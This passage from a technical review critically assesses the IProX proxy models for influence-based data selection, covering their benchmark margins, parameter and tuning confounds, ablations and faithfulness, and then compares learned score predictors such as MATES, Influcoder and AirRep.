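| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

The small IProX proxy beat the released one for all four targets and in six further comparisons, which used influence functions instead of TracIn, other training data, or selections of 1 and 20 percent. The margins ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points.

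A single difference of this size is weak evidence. BBH has 920 test questions and TyDiQA has 1,713, which gives the three-benchmark average a standard error of about 0.7 points. Some of that error cancels when two proxies are compared on the same questions, but each result also depends on a fine-tuning run, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. Ten wins out of ten are better evidence than any one margin, although six of them involve the same Llama target.

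A more serious complication is that the IProX proxy had more parameters than the released model in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is Qwen3, where a proxy with 1.5 billion parameters beat a released model with 1.7 billion by 0.37 points. When Chen and colleagues removed 90 percent of the parameters in Llama's compressible layers, the proxy's average fell to 46.67, below that of the released 1B model.

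IProX also had a tuning advantage. Chen and colleagues searched over three learning rates and four values of $\lambda$ for the alignment stage, while a released model has no such stage to tune. If they chose among the twelve settings by benchmark score, luck alone would make the best one look somewhat better.

The IProX proxies save time, but how much depends on this search. Computing influence took about 90 minutes on the full Llama model, 40 minutes on the released 1B model and 38 to 44 minutes on the IProX proxies. Building a proxy added 5 to 7 minutes. Repeating the alignment stage for all twelve settings would take 36 to 60 minutes and use up most of the saving. With a much larger dataset, the search would add little to the total time, because IProX needs only a small sample to build the proxy.

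### Which parts of the method matter

For the Llama target, Chen and colleagues removed parts of IProX one at a time. These are the averages over the three benchmarks:

| Version of IProX | 2.5B | 1.8B | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.97 | 47.94 | 47.54 |
| Without output matching | 48.75 | 47.61 | 46.85 |
| Without any alignment | 48.08 | 46.51 | 45.93 |
| Plain SVD, then alignment | 46.63 | 45.64 | 44.94 |

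The choice of compression method matters most. Switching to plain SVD lowers the average by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and alignment does not make up the loss. Even after alignment, the 2.5-billion-parameter SVD version averages less than the released 1B model, which scores 47.35. Gradient matching alone adds 0.7 to 1.1 points to a compressed proxy, and output matching then adds a smaller gain.

These results don't show why the reweighted SVD helps. It may preserve influence, or it may simply produce a more competent language model, which would also be better for selecting data. A useful control would weight the errors by the inputs alone, using $C_h$ without $C_\delta$, to minimise the error in each layer's output without using gradients. If that proxy worked equally well for data selection, the gradient weighting would be unnecessary.

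None of the ablations uses the KL term alone. Training a compressed proxy only to match the target's outputs would be an especially informative test of distillation, because the proxy starts from the target's own weights, and Stanton and colleagues found that a student needs to start fairly close to its teacher to match it.

The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' sweep over $\lambda$, the weight on output matching, for the 1.3-billion-parameter Llama proxy. The average was highest at a weight of 0.1 (47.54) and fell to 46.90 at 0.5. They attribute the drop to too much weight on the outputs overpowering the gradient matching. That would mean the two goals compete, as one would expect if similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. But the drop is only slightly larger than the unexplained variation between the proxies with little or no output matching.

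### Good selections and faithful scores

Accuracy after selection does not measure how faithfully a proxy reproduces the target's influence scores. A perfectly faithful proxy would be expected only to match the target, but five of the twelve IProX proxies in the main comparison led to higher accuracy than the target did, including all three for Gemma. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have also found that small models sometimes choose better training data than large ones. The five proxies gained accuracy either by departing from the target's ranking or by chance.

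Choosing data and explaining a model are different tasks. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. Selecting 5 percent of the data also depends only on the top of the ranking. Someone who wants to know which documents led to a harmful answer, or what each contributor's data was worth, needs accurate scores.

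The experiments also don't include a comparison with randomly selected data. On MMLU, the fine-tuned Llama models all scored between 55.9 and 56.8 whichever proxy was used to select the data, so the selection may hardly matter there.

Chen and colleagues could have checked faithfulness with almost no extra work by correlating the influence scores they had already computed on the targets and the proxies. Heo and colleagues show that such a check can be informative. On GPT-2, they compared many settings of their gradient compression with a reference influence function, and the settings that agreed more closely with the reference tended to have a higher LDS. The correlation between agreement and LDS was 0.95 when they measured agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 when they measured it on the whole ranking. The relationship might be weaker for proxies, since compressing a model changes more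 than compressing its gradients does.

### Predicting the scores from the text

Instead of training a model to imitate the target, the developer can compute influence on the target for a sample of examples, then train a small model to predict those scores from the text alone. *BLISS* (2025), a method for choosing pretraining data, uses both kinds of model. Its proxy model stands in for the large language model and predicts the next token. Its score model has a different final layer that returns a single number between 0 and 1, the estimated influence of the text. Running TRAK on the score model would make no sense, because the score model's gradients describe how it learns to predict scores.

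Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, used this approach to choose data during pretraining. To label an example, they trained the language model on it for one step and recorded how far the loss fell on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test. They then trained BERT-base, a small text encoder, to predict these labels, and used its predictions to choose a fifth of the data for the next 10,000 steps. Compared with random selection, this raised average accuracy on nine tasks by 1.3 points for a 410-million-parameter model and 1.1 points for a one-billion-parameter model.

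The predictions go out of date quickly because the labels change during training. Of 80,000 passages, the most influential one at step 10,000 had dropped to about 6,400th place by step 20,000. With regular relabelling, the predictions' rank correlation with the true labels reached about 0.7, but a predictor trained on labels from only one checkpoint never exceeded 0.5 on the others. For the billion-parameter model, producing all 160,000 labels took about 14 hours on eight GPUs.

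Chen and colleagues included a simple version of this idea, the Influence Scorer, as a baseline for IProX. They froze the released small model, added one trainable layer and fitted that layer to the target's influence scores on 1 percent of the data. With Llama as the target, the scorer's selections gave an average of 45.70, compared with 47.35 for selections based on the same small model's gradients. The scorer also did worse than the small model's gradients for both Qwen targets, but better for Gemma. It had few labels and almost no trainable weights, so these results are weak evidence about what a well-trained predictor could do.

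*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a better proxy. A regression model like the Influence Scorer gives each text one number, tied to a fixed evaluation set. Influcoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that the similarity between the embeddings of a training example and a test example predicts the similarity between the target model's gradients on them. It can therefore score a training example against a new test example. It also gets many labels from few gradients, since 3,000 training texts and 1,500 test texts need 4,500 gradients but give 4.5 million pairs.

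With Qwen3 4B as the target, a 68-million-parameter encoder trained on 300 samples matched the target's ranking better than gradients from the 1.7-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did. It also ran 35 times faster than an efficient gradient method on the target. If a developer can compute some gradients on the target, training an encoder to predict the target's scores may work better than using a smaller model's gradients. But the comparison used each example's influence averaged over all 800 test questions, and that average is easier to predict than the example's influence on a single answer.

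The encoder also failed on unfamiliar text. Kachler and colleagues trained one on instruction data for a different target, and its rank correlation was 0.60 on texts of the same kind but 0.06 on ordinary web pages. A gradient-based proxy has less of this weakness because it recomputes a gradient for every new text.

They left IProX out of their comparison because its scores tracked their reference too poorly. Their reference used only the gradients of LoRA adapters (small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning with less compute), while IProX approximates gradients of the full weights, so the mismatch isn't evidence that IProX is unfaithful. It shows that two reasonable definitions of influence on the same target can disagree, and a predictor can only learn the definition used to compute its labels.

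Some methods named after distillation train neither a proxy nor a score predictor. *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compresses the influence of each cluster of training images into a synthetic image. Fine-tuning the target on that image approximately undoes the cluster's effect. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* computes influence precisely for a few "landmark" examples and uses the results to estimate it for the rest.

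### Learning from retrained models

Labels from gradients carry over the errors of the gradient method. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, avoided this by taking labels from actual retraining. For their system, AirRep, they fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded each resulting model's loss on held-out examples. They then trained a 30-million-parameter text encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the model a lower loss on a given test example.

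AirRep scores a subset $S$ for a test example $x$ with

$$f(x,S)=\mathrm{Enc}(x)\cdot\sum_{z_i\in S}\alpha_i\,\mathrm{Enc}(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|\mathrm{Enc}(x)\cdot \mathrm{Enc}(z_i)|}}{\sum_j e^{|\mathrm{Enc}(x)\cdot \mathrm{Enc}(z_j)|}}$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the encoder. The weights $\alpha_i$ give more say to the few training examples that are strongly related to $x$. Because retraining is noisy, the training loss ignores pairs of subsets whose results are nearly equal.

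AirRep reached an average LDS of 0.262 on four instruction datasets that were not part of its training data. LoGra, the best gradient method in the comparison, reached 0.185, and the same encoder before AirRep's training reached 0.077. AirRep was barely ahead on two of the datasets (0.211 against 0.198, and 0.151 against 0.149) and far ahead on the other two.

Much of the advantage comes from the weights $\alpha_i$. Without them, AirRep's LDS was 0.198, only slightly above LoGra's. Since the weights depend on which other examples are in the subset, AirRep predicts the effect of a group without giving the examples fixed scores that add up to the total. This is useful for forecasting the result of a training run, but less useful for dividing payments among contributors.

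AirRep takes a lot of compute to set up, but very little to score examples afterward. Even a reduced version, trained on about 100,000 examples, beat a LoGra setting that used similar storage. With the time to produce labels and train the encoder included, this version was faster than LoGra when there were more than about 475,000 examples to score.

Influcoder's labels come from the gradients of one trained model, so its scores describe that checkpoint, to the extent that gradients can, whereas AirRep's scores describe the training procedure because its labels come from thousands of new training runs. This gives AirRep an advantage on the LDS, which also tests predictions against retrained models.

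AirRep also needs nothing from the target. Sun and colleagues applied the encoder they had trained on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it predicted those models' retraining results about as well as the best gradient methods. An outsider with suitable data and a small open model could do the same for a closed target. Although AirRep's scores are learned, this makes it closer to a proxy trained from scratch than to a distilled one. It would give the same scores for any two targets trained on the same data, even if they behaved very differently.
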